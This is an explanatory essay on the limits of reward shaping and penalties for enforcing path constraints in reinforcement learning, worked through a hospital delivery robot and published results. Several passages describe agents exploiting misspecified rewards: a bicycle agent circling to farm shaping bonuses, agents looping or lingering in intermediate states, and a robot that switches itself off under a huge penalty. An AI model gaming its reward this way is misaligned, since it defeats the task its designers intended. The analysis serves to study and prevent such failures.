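# Limits of reward shaping for expressing path admissibility criteria in reinforcement learning

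## What is a path admissibility criterion, and when does a reward express one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The designer writes the reward, which is usually their main way of specifying what the agent should do.

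A path admissibility criterion is a rule that separates acceptable paths, or acceptable distributions over paths, from unacceptable ones, regardless of the reward they earn. For example, a hospital delivery robot might have to keep out of a restricted ward on its way to deliver medicine. Designers usually first try to teach an agent such a rule through reward shaping, which means adding terms such as penalties or bonuses to the reward for reaching the goal. A suitable term is easy to find for some rules, but no term works for others, however large it is, depending mostly on the form of the rule.

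### States, actions, paths and rewards

The Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ. A state describes the situation at one moment; for a robot in a corridor, it might be just the location. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect those probabilities.

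A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action in each state, or random, with probabilities assigned to several. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, not on the time or on what happened before. An agent that follows a policy traces a path, the sequence of states and actions in one run, which much of the literature calls a trajectory. Because the environment or the policy may be random, one policy can produce many different paths, and in a given environment it defines a probability distribution over them.

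The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor γ: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. If γ is 1, rewards are not discounted, and the sum stays finite as long as runs end. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over the paths it might produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

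The most important restriction here is that the reward be Markov. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markov reward as one that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. If the state is the robot's location, a penalty for entering the ward is Markov, but a penalty for entering it a second time is not. The paper justifies the restriction on practical grounds. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and a reward over whole histories is a poor target for learning because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Four possible actions at each of ten steps already make over a million sequences.

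Abel and colleagues also distinguish using reward to define a task from using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task faster. Much work on reward shaping concerns the second use, including work on potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing the optimal policies. Expressing a path admissibility criterion is the first use, because the criterion is part of the task.

### The hospital robot and its four rules

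A robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a bed across a hospital. The state is the robot's location. The robot receives a reward of 20 for delivery, which ends the episode, and −1 for each step, with no discounting. The short route crosses a restricted ward and takes 4 steps, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16. The long route goes around the ward and takes 10 steps, for a return of 10. With nothing else in the reward, the optimal policy goes through the ward, since that return is 6 points higher. A disinfecting station is one step off a junction on the short route, before the ward door.

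The hospital might impose any of four rules:

- (a) The robot never enters the ward.
- (b) The robot enters the ward only after visiting the disinfecting station.
- (c) The robot enters the ward on at most 1 run in 20.
- (d) The robot is never anywhere from which it cannot reach the charger.

Rule (a) bans individual steps, so an inspector can check each step by itself, using only a camera over the ward door. The robot's best route under this rule is the long one, which has a return of 10.

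Whether a step through the door violates rule (b) depends on what the robot did earlier in the run, so a permitted step and a violation look the same on the camera over the door. Obeying the rule adds only two steps, one to the station and one back, so the robot delivers in 6 steps with a return of 14, well above that of the long route.

Rule (c) restricts the distribution of paths, so no single path violates it. The inspector cannot judge compliance from a log of one run through the ward, and needs either many runs or the policy itself. To maximise expected return under the rule, the robot should randomise, taking the short route on exactly 5 per cent of runs and the long route on the rest, for an expected return of 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.3.

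Rule (d) is about what remains possible. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal, and give the example that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. The agent need not actually return, and the hospital robot can likewise obey rule (d) without ever charging. Whether the robot obeys the rule depends on the building as well as on the robot's path. Suppose the long route passes a storeroom whose door opens only from the outside. If the robot rolls in and lets the door shut, it has broken the rule. If a porter has wedged the door open, the robot can make the same movements without breaking the rule.

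### Hard constraints and expected-cost constraints

Rules also differ in how much violation they tolerate. We can assign a cost of 1 to each entry into the ward and 0 to every other step. A hard constraint requires that violations have probability zero. An expected-cost constraint requires only that the discounted total cost, averaged over runs, stay at or below a budget d, so E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d, where cₜ is the cost at step t.

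Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the hard constraint as the limiting case, in which the budget equals the lowest cost that any path can have, commonly zero. Costs are never negative, so if the average cost is zero, every path with positive probability must have zero cost. Any higher budget gives what they call a soft constraint, which allows very high costs on some paths if those paths are rare enough.

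A criterion can also set a budget above zero and require every run to stay within it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a problem of this type, which requires the total cost of a run to stay within the threshold with probability 1. If the threshold is one entry, a robot that enters the ward three times on one run and not at all on the next two averages one entry per run, so it meets the average requirement but fails the every-run requirement.

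For a robot that enters at most once per run, rule (c) is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.05 entries per run. If the robot can enter more than once, the budget is stricter than the rule. A robot that enters twice on 1 run in 20 and never enters on the others satisfies rule (c), but it averages 0.1 entries per run, which exceeds the budget. Any robot that stays within the budget also satisfies rule (c), because the probability of at least one entry is never larger than the expected number of entries.

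*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same connection for a general cap δ on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It gives each of the T + 1 states in a run a cost of −δ/(T + 1), adds 1 to the cost of each unsafe state, and constrains the expected total cost to be at most zero. The negative terms sum to −δ, so the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the probability of reaching one. With discounting, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). The implication holds in only one direction, so replacing a probability cap with an expected-cost constraint may rule out policies that the cap would have allowed.

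### Three senses of "the reward expresses the rule"

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. They ask what task Alice has in mind and, separately, what signal conveys it to Bob. Rules (a) to (d) concern the task Alice has in mind. Whether some reward conveys them to Bob depends on which of three standards for conveying we use.

A reward expresses a rule in the weak sense if some optimal policy obeys the rule. It expresses the rule in the strong sense if every optimal policy obeys the rule and, among the policies that obey it, scores highest on the original reward terms for delivery and steps. It expresses the rule in the ranking sense if it ranks all policies as the designer would.

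A small numerical example based on rule (a) shows the differences. The reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each entry into the ward, and we compare the two routes with a clumsy third route that takes 15 steps and also avoids the ward.

| Penalty per entry | Through the ward, 4 steps | Long route, 10 steps | Clumsy route, 15 steps | Senses in which the reward expresses rule (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
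| 0 | 16 | 10 | 5 | none |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 | weak |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 5 | weak and strong |

At a penalty of 6, the two main routes have equal returns, and a learning algorithm may settle on either. At 7, the long route has the higher return. But the trip through the ward still returns more than the clumsy route, and a designer who regards the ward as off limits would rank the clumsy route higher. Raising the penalty to 12 corrects the order of these two, but the ward trip, which now returns 4, still ranks above a 17-step route that avoids the ward and returns 3.

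The strong sense also requires optimal policies to be the best of those that obey, because a policy can obey the rule without doing the task. Suppose the reward is −1 for entering the ward and 0 for everything else, including delivery. Every optimal policy then obeys rule (a), but a robot that wanders the corridors all day is as optimal as one that brings the medicine.

The weak sense is very easy to satisfy. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so at least one optimal policy obeys the designer's rule, provided that the rule can be obeyed at all.

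A less empty construction can single out any stationary deterministic policy. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the action that policy would take and −1 otherwise. No return can exceed 0, and following the chosen policy gives exactly 0, so that policy is optimal. Any other optimal policy must make the same choices in every state it visits. Skalse and Abate use this reward in an appendix, and because of it they call the question of expressing a task "rather trivial" when the task is just a desired stationary deterministic policy.

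Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, make the same point with rewards of +1 and −1. For the hospital robot, the version with 0 instead of +1 is safer. The robot's runs end at delivery and its rewards are not discounted, so with +1 for each correct step, a longer run would earn more, and one wrong step that lengthened the run by three steps would increase the total reward.

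Applied to rule (a), the construction gives a reward of 0 for each step along the long route and −1 for stepping off it. This reward expresses the rule even in the strong sense. But it doesn't refer to the ward or the delivery, because its designer had already worked out the route by hand, which was the problem the robot was supposed to solve. The construction also needs a stationary deterministic policy to copy. When the state is only the robot's location, rules (b) and (c) don't provide one, because the best policy under (b) passes the junction twice and turns a different way each time, and the best policy under (c) randomises.

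The ranking sense matters more when training stops short of the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate use it for most of their results because, they argue, learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments, and in robotics finding it is typically not feasible. The algorithm instead produces an imperfect policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies correctly. With a penalty of 7, a partly trained robot that has found only the clumsy route and the route through the ward gets more reward for going through the ward.

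That is a good argument, but the standard is severe. The designer must have a considered view on every pair of policies, including pairs that no one would deploy, and a reward can fail the standard without harm if training reaches the optimum. Abel and colleagues offer an intermediate standard, which they call the range version: every acceptable policy must have a higher value than every unacceptable one, but acceptable policies may differ in value.

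They show that the choice of standard can change the answer, using an example with two states and two actions where the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies must all be exactly optimal, no reward works, because both actions are then optimal in both states, which makes the unacceptable policy optimal too. The range version is easily met by giving a slightly smaller reward for the second action in each state. A proof that no reward expresses some rule therefore means little without knowing which sense of "express" it uses, and the proof is strongest when that sense is lax.

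### The reward hypothesis

The habit of writing rules into rewards reflects the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Keeping out of a ward is as much a purpose as delivering medicine, so the hypothesis covers path admissibility criteria, and a rule that no reward can express counts against it.

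*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. If a goal is a known deterministic policy without memory, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the hypothesis true because of the construction with rewards of +1 and −1.

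Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take a richer view, in which a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, a history being a finite path as the agent or the designer observes it. They then ask when some Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, orders policies in the same way. That is the ranking sense. Their theorem gives five conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient:

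- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount factor, and changes nothing else about how they compare.

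The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee that every history has a numerical utility u. The fifth allows u to be split into rewards for single steps. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r is the Markov reward.

These conditions are more restrictive than they sound. Let A be a clean delivery in 10 steps, B a clean delivery in 11, and C a trip through the ward. A designer who ranks them in that order and accepts continuity must agree that saving one step is worth some small but positive chance of entering the ward. Someone who treats rule (a) as absolute would refuse. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by this theorem, which is fair if it means that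 the conditions are now known. The theorem does not settle whether a given rule meets them, and Bowling and colleagues themselves discuss constrained problems that do not.

They also show that the first four conditions are enough if the reward need not be Markov and may depend on the entire history. The reward at each step can then be the change in utility from that step, and over a run these rewards add up to the utility of the whole path. But such a reward requires a complete memory of the run, and a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it. For the hospital robot, the reward function would need access to the full log of every run, even though rule (b) depends on a single entry in that log.

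## Can reward shaping impose a constraint and leave the goal unchanged?

Suppose the hospital wants to add a reward term that keeps the robot out of the ward without disturbing the reward for delivery. Potential-based shaping preserves the delivery goal because it never changes the optimal policies, but for the same reason it cannot rule out a route through the ward that was already optimal.

The question is confusing partly because "reward shaping" refers to both hints and terms that define the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the setup for hints: an auxiliary term F is added to the task reward R, and the agent trains on R + F but is evaluated on R alone. A penalty for entering the ward helps define the task and is not a hint, because the designer wants it to change how the trained robot behaves.

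Practitioners often don't separate shaping terms from the true reward. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports on a review of 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. Thirteen used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane or out of the oncoming one. He and his colleagues examined eight of these in full, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Keeping out of the oncoming lane looks like a path admissibility criterion, but a reader of such a paper can't tell whether the term is meant to impose that rule or only to guide learning.

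### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which added terms leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer is the potential-based term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Designers usually make Φ higher for states nearer the goal. If F has this form, every policy that is optimal with the term is also optimal without it.

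The proof consists of adding up the term along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. After discounting, step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The next step contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) and so cancels the first part. Everything in the middle of the path disappears in this way, like the sections of a folding telescope, and only the two ends remain:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run ends in a terminal state, the designer must set Φ to 0 there, which makes the first term zero. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path from a given starting state, so shaping does not change how those paths are ranked. The argument does not use the transition probabilities, as *Calculus on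 MDPs* (2022) notes, so a designer can rely on it without knowing how the environment works.

Suppose the designer tries to enforce rule (a), that the robot never enters the ward, by giving the ward a potential of −50 and every other location a potential of 0. The short route runs from the pharmacy to the junction, through the ward, and along a corridor to the bed. The table compares this potential with the fixed penalty of 7 per entry from the earlier example.

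| Step on the short route | Original reward | Added by the potential | Added by the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to junction | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction to ward | −1 | −50 | −7 |
| Ward to corridor | −1 | +50 | 0 |
| Corridor to bed | +19 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole route | 16 | 0 | −7 |

The robot loses 50 at the door and gets it back on the way out. The short route still has a return of 16, compared with 10 for the long one, and a potential of −5,000 would not change this. The robot doesn't get the fixed penalty back, so the short route's return drops to 9.

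Ending the run as soon as the robot enters the ward does not preserve the penalty for entering, because the ward is then a terminal state and its potential has to be 0. If the designer sets it to −50 anyway, paths that end there lose 50 relative to the others, but the shaping term is then an ordinary penalty and the theorem no longer covers it.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested shaping potentials on an agent that had to cross a small grid through the single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the run with no reward. One potential was based on straight-line distance to the goal, and another added a term that lowered the potential of cells next to the lava. The added term had no detectable effect on learning. Early in training, 56 per cent of runs ended in the lava with the added term and 53 per cent with the distance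 potential alone, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

The choice of potentials explains that last comparison. They were negative everywhere except at terminal states, so a step into the lava raised the potential to zero. From halfway along, such a step earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Over a whole run the shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training responds to the individual steps. The theorem does not cover behaviour during training, which matters if the rule has to hold then too.

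Adding memory to the potential doesn't help either. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states. If the potential returns to zero at the end of the run, the same cancellation occurs, so a potential that depends on whether the robot has visited the disinfecting station cannot enforce rule (b).

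### The converse, and the dilemma

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if F is not potential-based, then there exist a transition function and a reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. The designer's environment may not be one of these. For example, if the shortest route through a hospital already avoids the ward, a penalty for entering the ward doesn't change the optimal policy. But a designer who knows nothing about the environment can rely only on potential-based terms to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

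According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a change of reward in a single environment shifts the return of every possible path by the same constant if and only if the change is potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, ignoring transitions that can never occur. Any other change raises the return of some paths relative to others.

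If the best path breaks the rule, a shaping term cannot both preserve the optimal policies and make that path suboptimal. Making it suboptimal requires changing the relative values of paths, so breaking the rule is weighed against delivery and steps on the same reward scale. With a penalty of 7, the robot avoids the ward when the long route takes 10 steps. If building work lengthens that route to 12 steps, its return falls to 8, and the robot goes through the ward for a return of 9. A larger penalty would keep the robot out of the ward in this case, but how large it must be is a separate question.

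There is a small exception when an admissible path and an inadmissible one tie for the highest return. A tiny penalty on the inadmissible path then makes the agent prefer the admissible one, which still earns the highest original return. A potential-based term can't break the tie, because it changes both returns by the same amount.

Researchers have tried to get around the restriction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to convert any Markov reward into a potential-based version. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy, so it does not guarantee that a ward penalty will leave the goal unchanged. Their own method reduces the shaping reward as training proceeds, so that the optimal policy is the original one by the end. This is sensible for a hint, but once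 a ward penalty has faded to nothing, it no longer gives the robot any reason to stay out.

In published reward functions for driving, the reward for progress can outweigh the penalty for a crash. Knox compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which this comparison was possible, seven gave the crashing car the higher return. In his simplified illustration, the crashing car receives +1 for each of four steps of progress and -1 for the crash, for a total of +3, while the parked car receives 0.

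### The bicycle that rode in circles

A badly chosen shaping term can also keep the agent from reaching its goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They added rewards for progress towards the goal as a hint, but, as Bahrpeyma recounts, the agent rode in circles instead of arriving, because it could collect the shaping reward again on every lap.

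Khabibullaev and Dandekar reproduced the failure under controlled conditions. They rewarded their agent for every step that brought it closer to the goal and did not penalise steps away. On any closed loop the total approach equals the total retreat, so this bonus adds up to half the total movement in potential, which is positive. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells for ever gave a discounted return of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs learned either of the two tasks. When the same distance signal was given in potential-based form, the penalty for each retreat roughly cancelled the reward for the approach, and on the easier task the agents reached the goal in 97 per cent of their final test runs. The circling agents stayed out of the lava more than any others, dying in only 8 per cent of early runs, so the bonus produced fairly admissible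 behaviour without teaching the agents either task.

The hospital could make this mistake by rewarding compliance. Suppose the robot gets +2 for each step it takes outside the ward. After the usual penalty of 1 per step, it still gains 1 point each time, so it can increase its return without limit by wandering the corridors and never delivering anything. A bonus for each visit to the disinfecting station carries a similar risk.

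*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) guards against such loops when rewarding an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a complex task. It gives each bonus at most once per run and subtracts the bonuses at the end of successful runs. This keeps the bonuses from distorting the task, but a successful run then gains no overall reward for following the simple instructions.

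### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a small environment in which even a very small bonus of this kind does harm. The environment has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Moving from the instrumental state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent returns to the common state. Runs never end, and the score is the average reward per step.

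With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. Each cycle of 102 steps earns 99, an average of about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent by changing the reward in the instrumental state from −1 to M/20, which is 5. Staying there earns 5 per step. Continuing to the goal earns 105 per cycle, or about 1.03 per step, because the agent then has to wait through the common state again. The optimal policy under the new reward is therefore to stay in the instrumental state for ever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. This happens whenever the reward in the instrumental state exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which here is 0.99,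 less than 1 per cent of the reward for the goal.

The paper's main theorem covers rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning how well the agent can expect to do from there under the best policy. Let β be the weight on value. However small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under the mixed reward gets a true average of −1. The proof requires ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so when β = 0.1, it is enough that ε < 1/30 and M > 900.

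Whether the agent gets trapped in the instrumental state depends on how the designer rewards that state. If it has a potential of 5 and all other states have a potential of 0, the agent gains 5 on entering, gains nothing by staying, and loses 5 on leaving. The agent still receives −1 for each step it waits there, so the best policy is again to go on to the goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for this environment, and they expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real rewards. They identify two features that make other environments vulnerable. The agent can visit highly rewarding states only rarely, and it can linger in states that lead to them but give little reward themselves. The hospital robot's task has the first feature in an extreme form, since delivery ends the run. The same was true of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in a 2018 experiment they describe,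 where finishing a level ended the game. The agent's learned reward favoured states on the way to the key, and the agent stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely.

The result applies to rules that a designer enforces by rewarding good intermediate behaviour. A pure penalty doesn't create the same problem, because the agent gains nothing by incurring it, but a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

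### What shaping is good at

A defender of shaping could reply that it was never meant to impose constraints. Ng and colleagues wanted to shorten learning without changing the task, and they report substantial reductions in learning time. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, a potential based on the shortest safe path to the goal raised the final success rate from 76 to 93 per cent when the agent could see a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. The gain in learning speed was of borderline statistical significance in that setting and clearer with a five-by-five view. But shaping didn't help reliably. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and on an easier task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 unshaped runs did. These results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm.

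The reply is right about potential-based shaping. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding a potential Φ is equivalent to using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of how good each state is. Experience is supposed to correct that estimate, whereas the ward rule must hold whatever the robot learns. But this doesn't justify the common practice of putting rules and hints into one reward. Knox recommends first writing a reward that captures what the designer wants, without shaping, and then adding a separate shaping function only if learning needs help. For the hospital robot, the ward penalty belongs in the first function, and a potential that guides the robot along the long route could go in the second.

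## Is a large enough penalty enough?

A penalty of 7 keeps the hospital robot out of the ward until building work lengthens the other route, and then the designer needs a larger penalty. For a rule like (a), which bans individual steps, choosing an enormous penalty at the start works in principle. If the environment is finite and the robot is able to obey the rule, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy obey it, and so does every larger penalty. But the required size grows as violations become rarer or more distant, and the designer often has no way of knowing it. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. In several experiments, fixed penalties were either too weak to enforce the rule or strong enough to ruin the task, and one experiment showed both problems.

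### How a small risk raises the penalty

When the short route is certain to enter the ward, any penalty M above 6 is enough. If we add a service corridor alongside the ward, the robot can also reach the bed that way in 4 steps, but the floor is slippery, and on 1 run in 1,000 the robot slides through a side door into the ward before carrying on. The expected return of this route is 16 − 0.001M, which stays above the long route's 10 until M reaches 6,000. With a penalty of 7, the corridor returns 15.993 on average, so the robot takes it every time.

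As a hard constraint, rule (a) forbids both the corridor and the route through the ward, because each has a positive probability of violation. If the rule is instead expressed as a penalty, each route's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of violation. The corridor's expected penalty is a thousand times smaller than the ward route's, so the designer has to make the penalty a thousand times larger to compensate.

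### A penalty that is provably large enough

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, the designer knows its transition probabilities, and either γ is below 1 or every run ends. (The hospital robot could wander forever, but its return would then be minus infinity, so we can ignore policies that allow this.) Also suppose the starting state is viable, meaning that some policy starting there is certain to avoid every future violation.

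For any policy π, let J(π) be its expected return before penalties and N(π) its expected number of violations, discounted in the same way as the rewards. With a penalty of M per violation, the agent maximises J(π) − M·N(π). Three numbers matter:

- B is the best return J(π) of any policy, whether or not it obeys the rule.
- A is the best return of any admissible policy, that is, of any policy with N(π) = 0.
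- n is the smallest positive N(π) among stationary deterministic policies. There are only finitely many such policies, so n is above zero if any of them violates the rule.

The claim is that every optimal policy is admissible whenever

M > (B − A) / n.

To prove it, take any stationary deterministic policy that violates the rule. Its return before penalties is at most B and its expected number of violations is at least n, so its return after penalties is at most B − Mn, which is less than A by the choice of M. The best admissible policy incurs no penalties, so its return is still A, and the violating policy is not optimal.

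The remaining policies randomise or use memory. By a standard result for finite Markov decision processes, the pair (J, N) of any such policy is a weighted average of the pairs that stationary deterministic policies achieve. Its penalised return is the same weighted average of theirs, so it can reach the maximum only if every deterministic policy in the mixture does too. Those policies all have N = 0, so the mixture also has N = 0, which completes the proof.

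The penalty never applies to admissible policies, so their order depends only on the original return. The reward therefore expresses the rule in the strong sense, though not necessarily in the ranking sense.

In the hospital, B is 16, A is 10 and n is 0.001, which gives 6,000 again. The formula is exact here because the corridor has both the highest return and the smallest nonzero chance of a violation. In other buildings, its result can be higher than necessary. If the corridor took 9 steps and returned 11, a penalty above 1,000 would rule it out and a penalty above 6 would rule out the ward route, but the formula would still give 6,000. The exact threshold is the largest value of (J(π) − A)/N(π) among the deterministic policies that violate the rule.

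A designer with a complete model of the environment can search for a large enough penalty without calculating n. They can choose a penalty M, compute an optimal policy, check whether it ever violates the rule, and double M and repeat if it does. Once some optimal policy obeys the rule, every optimal policy obeys it at any higher penalty, because raising M lowers the score of every policy that violates the rule and doesn't change the scores of admissible policies.

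### A counterexample with a moving target

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which presents a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its first proposition is that in some settings "no finite additive penalty term" can guarantee that every optimal policy satisfies a hard constraint while preserving the original objective.

In the supporting example, the agent chooses once between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky action. The risky action earns a reward G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it violates the constraint and incurs a penalty of M. Its expected return is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε is below G/(G + M). So for any finite M, the agent takes the risk if ε is small enough.

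The algebra is right, but the example fixes the penalty first and then picks an environment where it fails. A designer chooses the penalty for a particular environment, whose ε is already fixed. If G is 10 and ε is 0.001, any M above 9,990 makes the safe action better, which matches the general threshold of (9.99 − 0)/0.001. The example therefore shows that no single penalty works in every environment, but not the proposition's claim that there is an environment in which every penalty fails.

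The phrase about preserving the original objective doesn't justify the proposition. If it means that the original optimal policy must stay optimal, no method, whether a penalty or a constraint, can succeed when that policy breaks the rule. If it means that the best admissible policy should be optimal, a penalty above the threshold is enough.

Besanson adds, more accurately, that the example is a recurring pattern and not a general theorem, and that it does not rule out a reward function that represents a constraint. A practical objection is that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically hard to handle.

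In practice, the designer has to know roughly how small the risk is to set a penalty, but nobody has to know G or ε to use a constraint with a budget of zero. Under that constraint, the agent only has to find out that the risk is not zero, and a single slip into the ward proves that.

### What the proof takes for granted

Designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't have a complete model of the environment, and without one they don't know n. Estimating it takes a lot of experience. A robot that uses the slippery corridor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of slipping at least once. If the true risk is one in a million, the penalty has to exceed 6 million, and a designer who has watched 3,000 runs without a slip can't tell that corridor from a perfectly safe one.

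A sufficient penalty is also hard to learn from. If the designer sets M to 12,000, twice what the corridor requires, the corridor's expected return is 4, well below the long route's 10. But the robot gets 16 on 999 runs in 1,000 and −11,984 on the other, so the gap of 6 points reaches three standard errors only after about 36,000 runs through the corridor, during which the robot enters the ward about 36 times.

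The proof also relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, which keeps n above zero. With continuous actions, n can be zero. Suppose the robot on the long route can cut a corner near the ward by any fraction x between 0 and 1. This adds 6x to its return but gives it a probability x² of entering the ward. Its penalised return is 10 + 6x − Mx². For any M above 3, this is highest at x = 3/M, which is never zero. With a penalty of 6,000, the robot still cuts the corner very slightly and enters the ward about once in 4 million runs. Every finite penalty fails here even though the environment stays fixed, so this is the kind of example Besanson's proposition needs.

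Continuity alone doesn't cause the failure, because a finite penalty works if the gain per unit of risk has an upper limit. If the probability of clipping the ward were x instead of x², the return would be 10 + (6 − M)x, and any penalty above 6 would keep the robot from cutting the corner at all. With x², the gain per unit of risk is 6/x, which grows without bound as the cut gets smaller.

Even there, a large penalty makes violations rare. If some admissible policy attains A, the optimal penalised return is at least A. A trained policy whose penalised return is within η of the optimum therefore has an expected number of violations of at most (B − A + η)/M. This holds for continuous environments and for imperfectly trained agents. With a penalty of 6,000 and a shortfall of 1 point, the hospital robot averages at most 7/6,000 entries per run, or about one entry per 860 runs. That is enough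 for a designer who can tolerate rare violations, but a hard constraint allows none.

Discounting weakens penalties that arrive late. Suppose the robot can skip a brake check, which gains it 1 point now but sends it rolling into the ward 1,000 steps later. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at that distance is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so M must be about 23,000 to offset the 1 point. At 2,000 steps, M must be more than 500 million. If the robot can postpone the accident indefinitely, no finite penalty is enough. A hard constraint doesn't have this problem, since discounting can't turn a positive probability of violation into zero.

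Finally, the starting state may not be viable. Suppose the long route also carries a risk of entering the ward, on 1 run in 10,000. Then no delivery route satisfies rule (a), and a planner that treats the rule as a hard constraint reports that the problem has no solution. An agent with a penalty M of 60,000 instead takes the long route for an expected return of 4, and the designer may never learn that the rule was impossible to keep. If the robot can also switch itself off in the pharmacy for a return of 0, the start becomes viable, and any penalty above 100,000 makes switching off the optimal policy. Most real routes carry some risk, so a penalty large enough to rule out every violation may also stop the robot from moving at all.

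### Safe value functions

Control theory, which deals with steering physical systems, has a version of the positive result. A value function gives the best return that an agent can expect from each state. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls a value function safe if every controller (policy) that is optimal for it is both safe and optimal for the constrained problem. The paper's main result is that any large enough penalty produces a safe value function, and so expresses the rule in the strong sense.

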